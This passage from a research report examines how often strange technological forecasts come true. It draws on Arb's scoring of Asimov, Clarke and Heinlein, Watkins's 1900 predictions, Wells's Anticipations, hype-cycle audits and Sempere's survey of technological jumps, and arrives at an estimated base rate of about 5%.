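Luu also warns against crediting a forecaster with boldness when only his boring predictions came true. Most of Kurzweil's few hits on Luu's list were tame, such as his prediction that the world economy would not collapse. An overall hit rate doesn't show this, which is a reason to score the strange predictions separately.

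### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb Research did score them separately. For Holden Karnofsky's study of the three science fiction writers, it spent about eight weeks collecting 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction, searching the files for predictions and scoring them with the help of paid contractors. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

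Arb marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses) and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

1. people generally knew it already;
2. most experts agreed with it;
3. it was speculative but in line with the trend;
4. it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed;
5. it was prescient, with no trend to go on.

*The track record of futurists seems fine* tabulates results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. It counts predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult and excludes ambiguous ones from the hit rates. The figures for the other predictions are the totals minus the difficult ones.

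| | Difficult predictions right | Other predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58%) | 115 of 253 (45%) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| All three | 25 of 62 (40%) | 146 of 327 (45%) |

Difficult predictions did slightly worse overall, but chance could easily have produced the gap. The data are consistent with difficult predictions doing anything from 18 points worse to 9 points better.

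The overall gap comes entirely from Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke together got 24 of 45 difficult predictions right (53%), compared with 128 of their other 284 (45%), a difference that could also easily be chance. If difficulty had made no difference to Heinlein's accuracy, the probability of so few hits among his difficult predictions would be about one in 200. Karnofsky describes him as predicting outlandish things about space travel and then ruling out things that are probably impossible anyway.

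Asimov's difficult predictions that came true include one from 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and book passages on the screens of their phones. He also predicted that the 2014 World's Fair would show life-size ballet on television in transparent cubes, but there was no such fair. In 1949 Clarke predicted that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was sure to be right.

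### Problems with the ratings

Karnofsky's percentages are generous because he left out near misses, and Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. Arb groups near misses with ambiguous cases, so the strictest approach is to count the whole category as wrong. This lowers the hit rates to 34% for difficult predictions (25 of 74) and 38% for the others (146 of 384), but hardly changes the gap between them.

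The difficulty ratings are a more serious problem, because the raters knew what had happened. In 1986, Clarke predicted that people would be receiving "antideath hormone therapy" by 2002. Arb's spreadsheet marks this wrong and gives it a difficulty of 1, the rating for things people already knew. It gives a 2, for expert consensus, to flying cars by 2019 and to Clarke's claim that a brain connected by wire or radio to suitable organs could take part in any conceivable experience. These failures are among the strangest predictions in the spreadsheet, but their ratings would put them with the ordinary ones. Moving ten such failures to the difficult group would lower its hit rate to 35% and raise the other group's to 46%, widening the gap from 4 points to 11.

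Hindsight could also make successes look less strange to the scorers than they were. Leech recalled often smirking at an old claim and then realising that it had come true under a different name. In 1964, Clarke correctly predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb later reduced the prediction's difficulty score from 4 to 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

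Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, which was 37 years for Clarke. In 1960 Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away, so Arb dated this prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France. Remote surgery is still uncommon, so the verdict may be fair, but it relies on a date Clarke didn't give. Assigning dates this way probably lowers the scores of strange predictions most, since their authors may have had a distant future in mind.

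Among the difficult predictions about technology that did have dates, 11 of 18 came true. That's impressive, but too few to support a conclusion.

Vague wording made some items nearly meaningless. The scorer described one of Clarke's correct predictions, that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, as "almost too vague to mean anything". Another sentence predicted that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, builders, crime fighters, nuclear inspectors and companions. Arb counted this sentence as five predictions and marked four of them right. Luu found that Arb had also marked a passage of questions about computers in sport as unambiguously right, although a question can't be right or wrong.

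Readers also disputed individual verdicts. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and was yours when you paid for it. Arb took this to mean commercial travel and marked it wrong, but Wright marked it accurate because people have paid for robot probes. One reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology would exist and that money would be the only obstacle. Heinlein also predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across the continent. Arb first marked this right, then changed it to ambiguous after the same reader objected that it was wrong.

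Arb offered $5 for each cell it changed because of a reader's correction, and the spreadsheet carries a warning that its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Karnofsky planned to revise his tables only if the corrections cast doubt on his overall conclusion. The corrections mentioned here would hardly affect an average over 389 predictions, but the difficult group has only 62. Changing the verdict on five of those in the same direction would move the group's hit rate from 40% to either 32% or 48%.

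Even if every prediction were scored correctly, the results would still need a benchmark. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear one for judging whether getting half your predictions right is good, or no better than listing things that might happen and flipping a coin for each. It would help to know what informed people in 1964 would have said about the same predictions. A record of what sceptics said at the time would show how often they were right and whether their reasons were good.

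### Scoring by language model

Scoring hundreds of predictions by hand takes a lot of work, so in 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tried to automate part of it. For *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's language models to find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o was inconsistent, finding between 6 and 17 predictions in the article on different runs. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17.

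In a representative run, the software found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had taken from the article. It gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb, and its other scores were usually harsher than his. Spicer suspects the software skipped two of the missing predictions because they were about birth rates, not technology, and merged the other two with similar ones about space. He expects better instructions to raise agreement on scores to about 90%.

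That is promising, but ten predictions are too few to establish how reliable the method is. The true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Some of Arb's own verdicts are also doubtful, so a verdict that agrees with Arb's may still be wrong.

Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be harder. A language model would rate with hindsight, as human raters do, because it learned from text written after the outcomes were known. One way around this would be to give it what people wrote about each idea at the time and have it rate strangeness from that alone. Automated scoring would help most with testing strangeness, because a good test needs far more than 62 difficult predictions.

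### Degrees of strangeness

Kahn and Wiener's lists suggest that strange forecasts do much worse than others, while Arb's scores suggest little difference. The two sources probably measured different degrees of strangeness. Only three of Clarke's predictions got a difficulty of 5, so Arb's difficult group consists mostly of predictions that went somewhat beyond the trend or gave odd details. A phone with a screen for documents was a bold idea in 1964, but unlike antigravity and suspended animation, it needed no new science.

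If so, a forecast that goes a little further than experts expect may be about as reliable as an ordinary one, while a forecast that needs several discoveries nobody knows how to make will almost certainly fail within a few decades. Heinlein's record fits this explanation, since his difficult predictions were more extravagant than Asimov's. But the explanation was formed after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on a fresh set of predictions.

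Arb's data show a much clearer gap between predictions about technology and predictions about its effects. The three writers got 110 of 216 predictions about what technology could do right (51%), but only 61 of 173 about how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). The gap is too large to put down to chance. It matches what Wise found for predictions made between 1890 and 1940, and it fits Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge what is feasible better than they foresee which inventions people will buy. Dixon's prediction about phone lines failed in the same way, since the technology became cheap but people used something else.

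## Whether remembered successes are a biased sample

Most people never read complete lists of forecasts like those that Arb and Albright scored. They come across old forecasts one at a time, when a journalist or speaker thinks one is worth repeating. In the invented example of biased memory, people recalled hits eight times as often as misses. To check that ratio, a researcher can read everything that a reputed prophet forecast and see which parts later writers quote.

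### Watkins's 28 predictions

In December 1900 the journalist John Elfreth Watkins published predictions for the next hundred years, under 28 headings, in the American women's magazine Ladies' Home Journal. He expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear, for example. Watkins wrote that he had asked "the wisest and most careful men" in American institutions to forecast for their own fields. If so, he was reporting expert opinion, although Mental Floss' *Fact Check* points out that he didn't name any of the experts.

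The article is well known today mainly because The Saturday Evening Post (2011) revived it. Jeff Nilsson, the history editor, sorted Watkins's predictions into wrong, partly wrong and right, and wrote that he deserved to be remembered. Another writer soon published *Ten 100-year predictions that came true*, which also listed four that had not.

The table compares both articles with the full list. A heading counts as mixed if part of it had come true by 2000 and another important part had not.

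| | Headings | Mostly right | Mixed | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 28 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Covered by The Saturday Evening Post | 17 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Covered by *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mostly right headings include colour photographs sent from China within an hour, live pictures from other continents, wireless telephones, and cars in place of horses. The mostly wrong ones include peas as large as beets, the end of house-flies, and ships that reach Liverpool from New York in two days. Some of these judgments are debatable because, as Rose (2007) observes in *The next (last) 100 Years*, Watkins was sometimes right and wrong in the same prediction. Under one heading, he predicted that machines would show a living heart inside the chest and that doctors would send most drugs through the skin by electric current instead of having patients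 swallow them.

Each article left out about a third of the list, covering six of the eight mostly right headings and six of the eleven mostly wrong ones. A hit was therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a miss to be mentioned. That is far below the eightfold ratio in the invented example, and with so few headings the difference between hits and misses could be chance. If people always retold forecasts with the 1.4 ratio, a true success rate of 5% would look like about 7%.

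Generous marking distorted the record more than omission did. Ten successes and four failures give a hit rate of 71%, but the ten include a prediction of strawberries as large as apples, which the writer concedes was over-optimistic, and one of an American population of 350 to 500 million, when the real figure in 2000 was about 280 million. In the table, only four of the ten are marked mostly right. Over the full list, 29% of the headings are marked mostly right, and 61% are marked either mostly right or mixed.

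The choice of forecaster probably biases the sample more than the choice of predictions from his list. Language Log's *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas* rates Watkins as more successful than most science fiction, and Nilsson would have had little reason to revive a list that looked bad. Many other people were writing about the future at the time. A bibliographer told the novelist H. G. Wells of more than a hundred fictional books and pamphlets on the subject, and few readers now could name five of them.

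### Wells's *Anticipations*

Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* was a serious forecast without a story. The table lists some of its main forecasts on transport, cities and war (Wells, 1902).

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lorries, buses and private cars take much of the railways' traffic | Right |
| Special roads for motor vehicles, with thousands of miles built abroad by 1910 | Right, but mostly from the 1930s on |
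| Fast travel spreads cities over whole regions | Right |
| New York, Philadelphia and Chicago each probably reach 40 million people | New York's whole region has about half that |
| An aeroplane flies and lands safely, "very probably before 1950" | The Wright brothers did it in 1903 |
| Flying never seriously changes transport | Wrong |
| Riflemen in trenches hold a long front until one side wins command of the air | The deadlock came in 1914, but aircraft didn't break it |
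| Flying machines with steel prows ram enemy balloons | Wrong |
| Submarines mostly endanger their own crews | German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War |

Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He thought foul air would turn a first-rate sailor into a second-rate one, and that a crew under water would be nearly blind and would hit a ship only by luck. These were fair objections to the submarines of 1901, but like the people who forecast the market for mobile phones, he judged an invention by an early version.

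H. G. Wells expected people to build aeroplanes and fight with them, but he doubted that flying would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication", since people get giddy and have to come down to earth to live. Watkins also thought that airships would not compete with ships and land vehicles for passengers. These two are among the best remembered forecasters of their time, and their failure to foresee mass air travel shows that not all the errors of famous forecasters come from too much enthusiasm.

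Wells also gets credit for forecasting the tank. In *Anticipations* he reasoned that "a sort of land ironclad" would appear, but he could picture only slow, defensive iron tortoises that hidden infantry would rush, and he admitted that he detested them. In his 1903 short story "The Land Ironclads", the machines win a battle. People remember the story rather than the earlier passage, much as they might remember whichever of Robert Heinlein's two predictions about the common cold had come true.

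Short accounts of Wells's *Anticipations* vary in what they leave out. A bookseller's blurb names three hits and one miss, the submarines. Project Gutenberg's automatically generated summary calls the predictions "remarkably prescient" and names no misses. Neither mentions the forecast about air travel, or Wells's certainty that the dominant nation of 2000 would be the one that most resolutely "educates, sterilizes, exports, or poisons" what he called the People of the Abyss, the poor whom he considered useless. Inverse's *When Submarines Were "Death Traps"*, by contrast, is entirely about his best-known mistake, though it misquotes him, changing "founder" to "floundering".

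### The Extropians

A community can also look prophetic if people remember only part of its record. The Extropians were a 1990s online group that distrusted government and wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. When he read the group's archived forum, he was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996.

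AI was only one of the technologies that excited them. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, describes a group that wanted to push ahead as fast as possible with everything from the internet to body modification, nanotechnology and cryogenics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when various advances would arrive, including indefinite human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Neither exists in 2026. Matthews was referring to Tabarrok's 2023 review of these estimates when he mentioned the group's failures.

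A founder of the Extropy Institute, quoted by Roots of Progress, remembers the community differently. He points out that many ideas now considered prophetic appeared on its email list in the early 1990s, that Hanson became a very well-known economist, and that the novelist Charles Stross drew on the list for *Accelerando*. He also credits several members with creating Bitcoin, though nobody has established who did. Few of these achievements are forecasts that came true.

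This matters for Matthews's argument because he now places much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago, a group he picked by its most spectacular success. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who are in that group, also belonged to a community that expected many things that haven't happened. The group's record on AI is a good reason to listen to its members about AI, but a much weaker reason to believe them about lifespans or asteroids. Anyone who had trusted the Extropians equally on every subject in 1995 would have done badly.

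### Why one bold success can be a bad sign

A forecaster's reputation can rest on misleading evidence. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the information knows that a striking clue is probably somewhat misleading and predicts something closer to the average. A forecaster who relies on intuition takes such clues at face value and makes many more extreme predictions, a few of which come true.

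An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Two people each forecast the sales of 10,000 new products. Sales follow a bell curve, and a big hit is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above average, as about 228 of them do. The only clue for each product is its true sales figure plus a random error that varies as much as sales do, so on average half of a clue's distance from average sales is error. The careful forecaster predicts sales only half as far from average as the clue, while the gut forecaster uses the clue itself as the forecast.

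| | Careful forecaster | Gut forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Big hits predicted | 23 | 786 |
| Predictions of big hits that came true | 14 | 144 |
| Share that came true | 61% | 18% |

The gut forecaster's errors are typically about 40% larger than the careful one's. But if the two types are equally common, gut forecasters make 144 of every 158 correct predictions of a big hit, or 91%. Someone who knows only that a person once predicted a big hit should therefore bet that the person is the less accurate type. Seeing all of a gut forecaster's predictions would correct the mistake of judging her by her hits, because they would include her 642 false alarms.

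The result depends on the assumption that all forecasters have equally good information. Someone with nearly perfect information would predict almost all 228 big hits, more than the gut forecaster does. A bold success is therefore a bad sign about a forecaster only where overreaction is common and much better information is rare. That seems to describe people forecasting inflation from the same published statistics reasonably well, but it does not describe Robert Goddard, who had tested rockets in a vacuum himself.

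Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments, and the results were consistent with the model. According to Warwick Business School, the participants who made the wild predictions were more tolerant of risk and of being nonconformist.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes a study of three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those who won fame with one or two contrarian successes were wrong more often than not. The economist Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was for low inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of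 55 forecasters.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that people who don't understand this effect may end up giving forecaster-of-the-year awards to "a procession of cranks".

A writer on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. He also finds the measure of boldness strange. It is based on forecasts more than 20% away from the average prediction, and he thinks chance would produce its correlation of 0.53 with forecasters' average error. The second objection is partly right. The average forecast is usually fairly close to the truth, so people who stray from it usually make larger errors. But this is much of what Denrell and Fang claim, and it would still surprise anyone who took a bold success as proof of skill.

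The complaint about the dates is stronger. A correlation of 0.53 among some 55 forecasters would be hard to attribute to luck if their results were independent, but they all faced the same few surprises. Three years of inflation may contain only two or three very unusual outcomes, and a different three years might have favoured different people. The field data therefore add only modest support to the model. They also concern near-term forecasts, so the result applies only by analogy to people who predicted moon rockets or thinking machines.

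### Famous blunders, real and invented

People collect failed predictions as well as successful ones. *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, is an anthology of authorities who were wrong, many of them because they had declared something impossible. It leaves out people who doubted a forecast and were right, who would make dull reading. Some people must have correctly doubted Goodyear's moving sidewalks and O'Neill's space colonies. A reader of the anthology will therefore overestimate the risk of dismissing a strange forecast.

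Some of the best-known failed forecasts were never made. Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner in 1899, is supposed to have said that everything that can be invented has been invented. There is no record of him saying this, and in 1902 he said that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant. The line may come from an 1843 report in which an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote that progress was so rapid it seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth meant this rhetorically and went on to plan for more patents.

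Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found a source from the time. The quote most likely comes from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, also Thomas Watson, said that IBM had expected orders for five machines on a sales trip and had come home with 18. If so, the famous failed forecast began as a report of better sales than expected.

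Invented quotations can make enthusiasts look bad too, as in *Life* magazine's disputed quotation of Minsky. People seem to repeat whatever makes the speaker sound most foolish. Lewis Strauss's "too cheap to meter", which he offered as his own opinion and not the government's, is far better known than the International Atomic Energy Agency's forecast of nuclear capacity, which was the more important mistake. The failures people remember are therefore probably sillier than the average failure, which makes people who forecast strange things look worse than they were.

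### What people notice at the time

Forecasts also survive or disappear for reasons that nobody could have known when they were new. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even a chronicler who recorded everything as it happened could not tell which events were historic, because that depends on what happens later. Risi et al. (2019) tested this idea in *Predicting history*, using two million declassified cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Historians had later selected the most important ones for a compendium, about 0.1% of the total according to Penn Engineering's *Duncan Watts on Algorithms for Predicting History*.

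The researchers scored each cable by how important it had seemed to officials at the time. Scientific American reports that the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to appear in the compendium than the lowest-scoring ones, and that the most common errors were cables that had seemed important but later proved not to be. The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, calls this "a kind of narcissism of the present". Risi and colleagues then trained computer models on the cables. The models did much better, but they still labelled too many documents as historic and missed many that were, and both errors grew as the number of cables increased.

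A difference of four percentage points is large when only one cable in a thousand is important. If the lowest-scoring cables almost never made the compendium, a top-scoring one had about a 4% chance, some forty times the average. The officials had some ability to recognize important cables, but roughly 96% of those that looked most important still turned out not to matter. Anyone searching for rare successes among outlandish forecasts has the same difficulty.

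The cables are also an unusually good archive. Nobody kept a comparable archive of two million forecasts from the 1970s, and the forecasts that survive are mostly ones that a publisher printed or a librarian thought worth keeping. Because Watkins's whole list exists, a researcher can show that writers leave out part of it. Nobody can do the same check for a forecast made in a lecture and never written down.

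### Which way the bias runs

The net bias probably favours successes, and the best reason to think so is simple counting. Suppose a well-read person can name ten strange forecasts that came true and ten that failed. If people made 1,000 such forecasts and 50 came true, she remembers 20% of the successes and about 1% of the failures. Judging by her examples, she would think the success rate is 50% when it is 5%. To get the rate right, she would have to remember 19 failures for every success, and few people know that many. An evenly balanced set of examples is a biased sample unless about half of strange forecasts come true. None of the ten ideas on Kahn and Wiener's far-out list did, and the three science fiction writers were right about only 40% of the predictions that Arb rated difficult.

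Two things work against this bias. Hindsight bias makes successful forecasts seem less remarkable than they were. Fame also doesn't seem to depend much on accuracy. The well-known futurists whom Luu graded did very badly, which would be odd if people remembered them mainly for being right.

The size of the bias remains a guess. The two articles about Watkins suggest that hits are 1.4 times as likely to be recalled as misses, while for the person with ten examples of each, hits are 19 times as likely. The first figure is probably too low for popular memory as a whole, because both writers had the complete list in front of them. The second rests on an assumed success rate. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio, which a researcher could do by asking several hundred people to name every old prediction they can think of and checking the answers against a complete list, such as Kahn and Wiener's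 135 items.

A biased sample of successes may mislead people even when they know it is biased. In an experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), people saw examples of successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, and then bet on a new company. Those who saw dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's company than those who saw graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

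## Estimating a base rate for outlandish forecasts

Because the strange forecasts people remember are a biased sample, a fair estimate of how often such forecasts come true has to start from a list. The list needs four things:

1. someone fixed its contents before anyone knew the outcomes;
2. informed people judged how strange each forecast was when it was new;
3. each forecast has a date;
4. the scorers follow a stated rule for what counts as coming true.

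No published study seems to meet all four criteria. Whole Earth Review's *Unthinkable Futures* (1993) is strange enough, since it is a list of deliberately improbable ideas. But its compilers explained fifteen years later that they had mainly wanted to show how unpredictable the future would be. Because nobody believed the ideas, their hit rate would not measure how often real forecasts come true.

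Elon University keeps a timeline of predictions that futurists and scientists made between 2000 and 2006. Its entries for 2015 include human cloning, which still has no confirmed case, and autopilot vehicles, which arrived late and only in some cities. The dates for many of the predictions have passed, so someone could score them, but they would also have to find out how strange each prediction sounded at the time.

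| List | Fixed beforehand | Strangeness judged at the time | Dated | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's two shorter lists | Yes | Yes, by the authors | Yes | No |
| Arb's difficult predictions | No | No | Mostly dates that Arb assigned | Yes |
| *The Book of Predictions* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's Delphi surveys | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but without regard to the date |
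| *Unthinkable Futures* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Kahn and Wiener's shorter lists come closest, but only this report has scored them. The two men were also professional futurists drawing on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so ideas they considered merely less likely may have struck other informed people as absurd.

The gap in the literature exists because hardly anyone decades ago had a reason to ask informed people how strange each forecast sounded. A researcher who started a proper study today would have to collect ratings of current forecasts and wait until about 2050 for the results.

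### Audits of hyped technologies

Researchers can avoid relying on famous forecasters by using lists of technologies instead. Since 1995 Gartner, a research and consulting firm, has published charts that place emerging technologies on a "hype cycle". The curve rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gently towards everyday use. Supporters of a technology in the trough can cite the curve to argue that it will recover.

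The investor Michael Mullany looked for a retrospective of these hype cycle charts, found none and wrote one, Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that nobody remarks on it, and emergent computing, which disappeared. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready but took decades longer. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion from the charts of 2000 to 2016 that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He attributes people's belief in the cycle to survivorship bias and hindsight bias.

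The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

These two figures put limits on the overall success rate. If 40% of the technologies that fall into the trough recover, and those recoveries amount to a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies fall into the trough and three in ten never get out. The Economist found that many technologies come into wide use without a boom and bust, but some of the half that never fall into the trough presumably fade away. The overall success rate is therefore somewhere between 20% and 70%.

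That range is weak evidence about outlandish forecasts, because companies were already asking Gartner's analysts about these technologies. If strangeness lowers the chance of success, outlandish forecasts should do worse. The charts are also an incomplete record. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, points out that some technologies vanish from later editions, and that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the upward slope. The curve came from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for an invention peaks well before the invention becomes useful to a company's computer department. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies would fail, and he did not claim that they all recover.

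### Breakthroughs without a scorecard

Each year since 2001, *MIT Technology Review* has named ten breakthrough technologies that it expects to change people's lives. In *techno-optimism and the flop*, Duarte and Zhang (2025) asked the magazine to assess which of its 240 choices had flopped. So far, they write, it has reassessed only the first list. Their examples of flops include phones with 3D interfaces, chosen in 2010, and a treatment chosen in 2007 that was supposed to heal open wounds instantly. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* announces a 2026 editorial in the magazine, which grew out of an MIT course, on why some of the breakthroughs failed.

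In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), the technology economist Jeffrey Funk complained that many of the magazine's forecasts had not materialised and that it kept forecasting essentially the same technologies under new names. He gave no counts there, and the repetition would distort any count, because one failed technology that appeared on five lists would count as five misses.

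Funk did give one example of a failed forecast with a deadline. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, but by 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, its most hyped products, was well under $5 billion. The comparison exaggerates the miss, because nanotechnology includes more than these two materials. Funk was right to doubt the hyperloop, but he also thought people were too excited about solar cells, electric vehicles and AI, all of which have grown enormously since.

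A complete scorecard of the magazine's roughly 250 items could estimate its hit rate to within about six percentage points, but the scorers would first have to decide what counts as success. In 2015 the magazine chose Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from balloons. Google shut it down in 2021, but satellites now do much the same job. Loon would count as a miss if scorers judged the chosen technology, but it might count as a hit if they judged whether people got what it promised. Duarte and Zhang suggest that the magazine name the goal alongside each technology so that scorers could report both results.

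### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Many outlandish forecasts depend on a technology making a sudden jump. To estimate how often this happens, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies for *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took them from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind and read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia. He judged that 19 had made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. For example, he recorded a big jump for aviation in *Added techprior database* (2020), on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

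Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, had used a stricter method. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 trends and identified ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. But the group had searched for jumps, so it could not estimate how common they are. Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass the group's tests, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

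A commenter who knew AI Impacts' work checked this guess. The group had already investigated seven of the 12 technologies to which Sempere gave a big jump, and had confirmed the jump in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about 5 in 50 would be confirmed, which is close to Sempere's figure. He also admitted that someone interested in sudden jumps may see too many of them.

The jumps Sempere identified took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He converts this, with caveats, into about a 1% chance per year that a technology will jump, given that it ever does. A forecast that a particular technology will make a big leap within ten years would then have about a 2% chance of being right, or about 1% by the stricter standard. Even these figures may be too high, because Wikipedia's list covers technologies that mattered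 and leaves out those that never worked.

### An estimate

The table compares the best available lists. Each bracket gives a 95% interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result by chance. Arb's strict figure counts near misses and ambiguous cases as wrong, and its lenient figure leaves them out.

| Forecasts | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, far-out (10) | 0% (0–31%) | 0% (0–31%) |
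| Kahn and Wiener, less likely (25) | 0% (0–14%) | 16% (5–36%) |
| Both of these lists (35) | 0% (0–10%) | 11% (3–27%) |
| Psychics in *The Book of Predictions* (93) | 6% (2–14%) | 14% (8–23%) |
| Arb's difficult predictions (74 strict, 62 lenient) | 34% (23–46%) | 40% (28–54%) |

Ten forecasts give very little information about the base rate. If one far-out forecast in five came true, a list of ten would still contain no successes about 11% of the time. If the true rate were one in ten, this would happen 35% of the time. With 25 forecasts and a true rate of one in five, it would happen less than 0.5% of the time, so finding no successes on the longer list would be strong evidence against a rate that high. The real ranges are wider than the table suggests because the forecasts are not independent. A breakthrough in brain science, for example, might have fulfilled several of Kahn and Wiener's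 items at once.

Even with no successes in 35 attempts, the true rate may be above zero. A common correction, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 37, or about 3%. The psychics got 6% of their predictions right, although some of their predictions were ordinary. Heinlein also got 6% of his difficult predictions right.

This report estimates that about 5% of outlandish forecasts come true by a date a few decades ahead, with a plausible range of 2 to 10%. Under lenient scoring, the range is about 10 to 25%. The upper end counts late and partial fulfilment, and is based on Kahn and Wiener's 35 stranger items, 8 of which had at least partly happened by late 2026.

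How strange a forecast must be to count affects the base rate more than either of these choices. Including forecasts that go only a step beyond the visible trend, as most of Arb's difficult predictions do, raises the rate under strict scoring from about 5% to about 34%, whereas lenient scoring only doubles or triples the rate for far-fetched forecasts. People who disagree about how often strange forecasts succeed may therefore have different forecasts in mind.

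The rate for all strange forecasts, published or not, is probably below 5%, because publishers presumably reject many of the worst. But the rate could be higher for forecasters who seriously commit to a date, since they may know something that Kahn and Wiener, who offered their 35 items only as possibilities, did not. To measure a rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, a researcher would need about 450 forecasts, more than twelve times as many as Kahn and Wiener's shorter lists contain.

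### Is the class too mixed?

Even if all these figures are right, 5% may be the wrong place to start. Suppose that 10 of 100 outlandish forecasts concern products that have been getting steadily cheaper, and that three of those 10 come true, along with two of the other 90. The overall rate is 5%, but it is 30% for the first group and about 2% for the second, so 5% is a poor estimate for any forecast on the list.

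The record suggests that other features predict success better than strangeness does. Kahn and Wiener did best in computing, where, according to Albright, falling costs and growing capabilities were already apparent in 1967. Readers could have used those trends at the time. Political support mattered for the Moon base, and the lack of paying customers mattered for the space colonies. The technology analyst Benedict Evans observes in *Not even wrong* that aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers were all expensive and impractical at first, and that people dismissed them as toys. If he is right, an invention's early silliness is a poor guide to its prospects, and a forecaster should ask how fast it is improving.

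Known physics rules out few of these forecasts. Three of Kahn and Wiener's 35 stranger items, antigravity and the two about extrasensory phenomena, conflict with it, and removing them raises the lenient rate only from 11% to 13%. Most of the other failures, such as suspended animation, break no known physical law, but nobody has worked out how to achieve them.

Cost trends have a weakness too. Funk recommends looking for measurable progress, but he notes that almost every successful technology shows it, as do some that nobody has commercialised, such as high-temperature superconductors. A forecaster who sees steady improvement still has to ask whether it will continue until people want to buy the technology.

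People who distrust narrow reference classes say that forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing the class. Gerard complains that Bitcoin's advocates constantly compare it with the internet, and says they do so only to excuse its failure in the wider market. The internet has been so successful that almost anything classed with it looks promising.

Honest people can reach very different answers as well. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, careful readers asking how often technologies jump had four figures to choose from:

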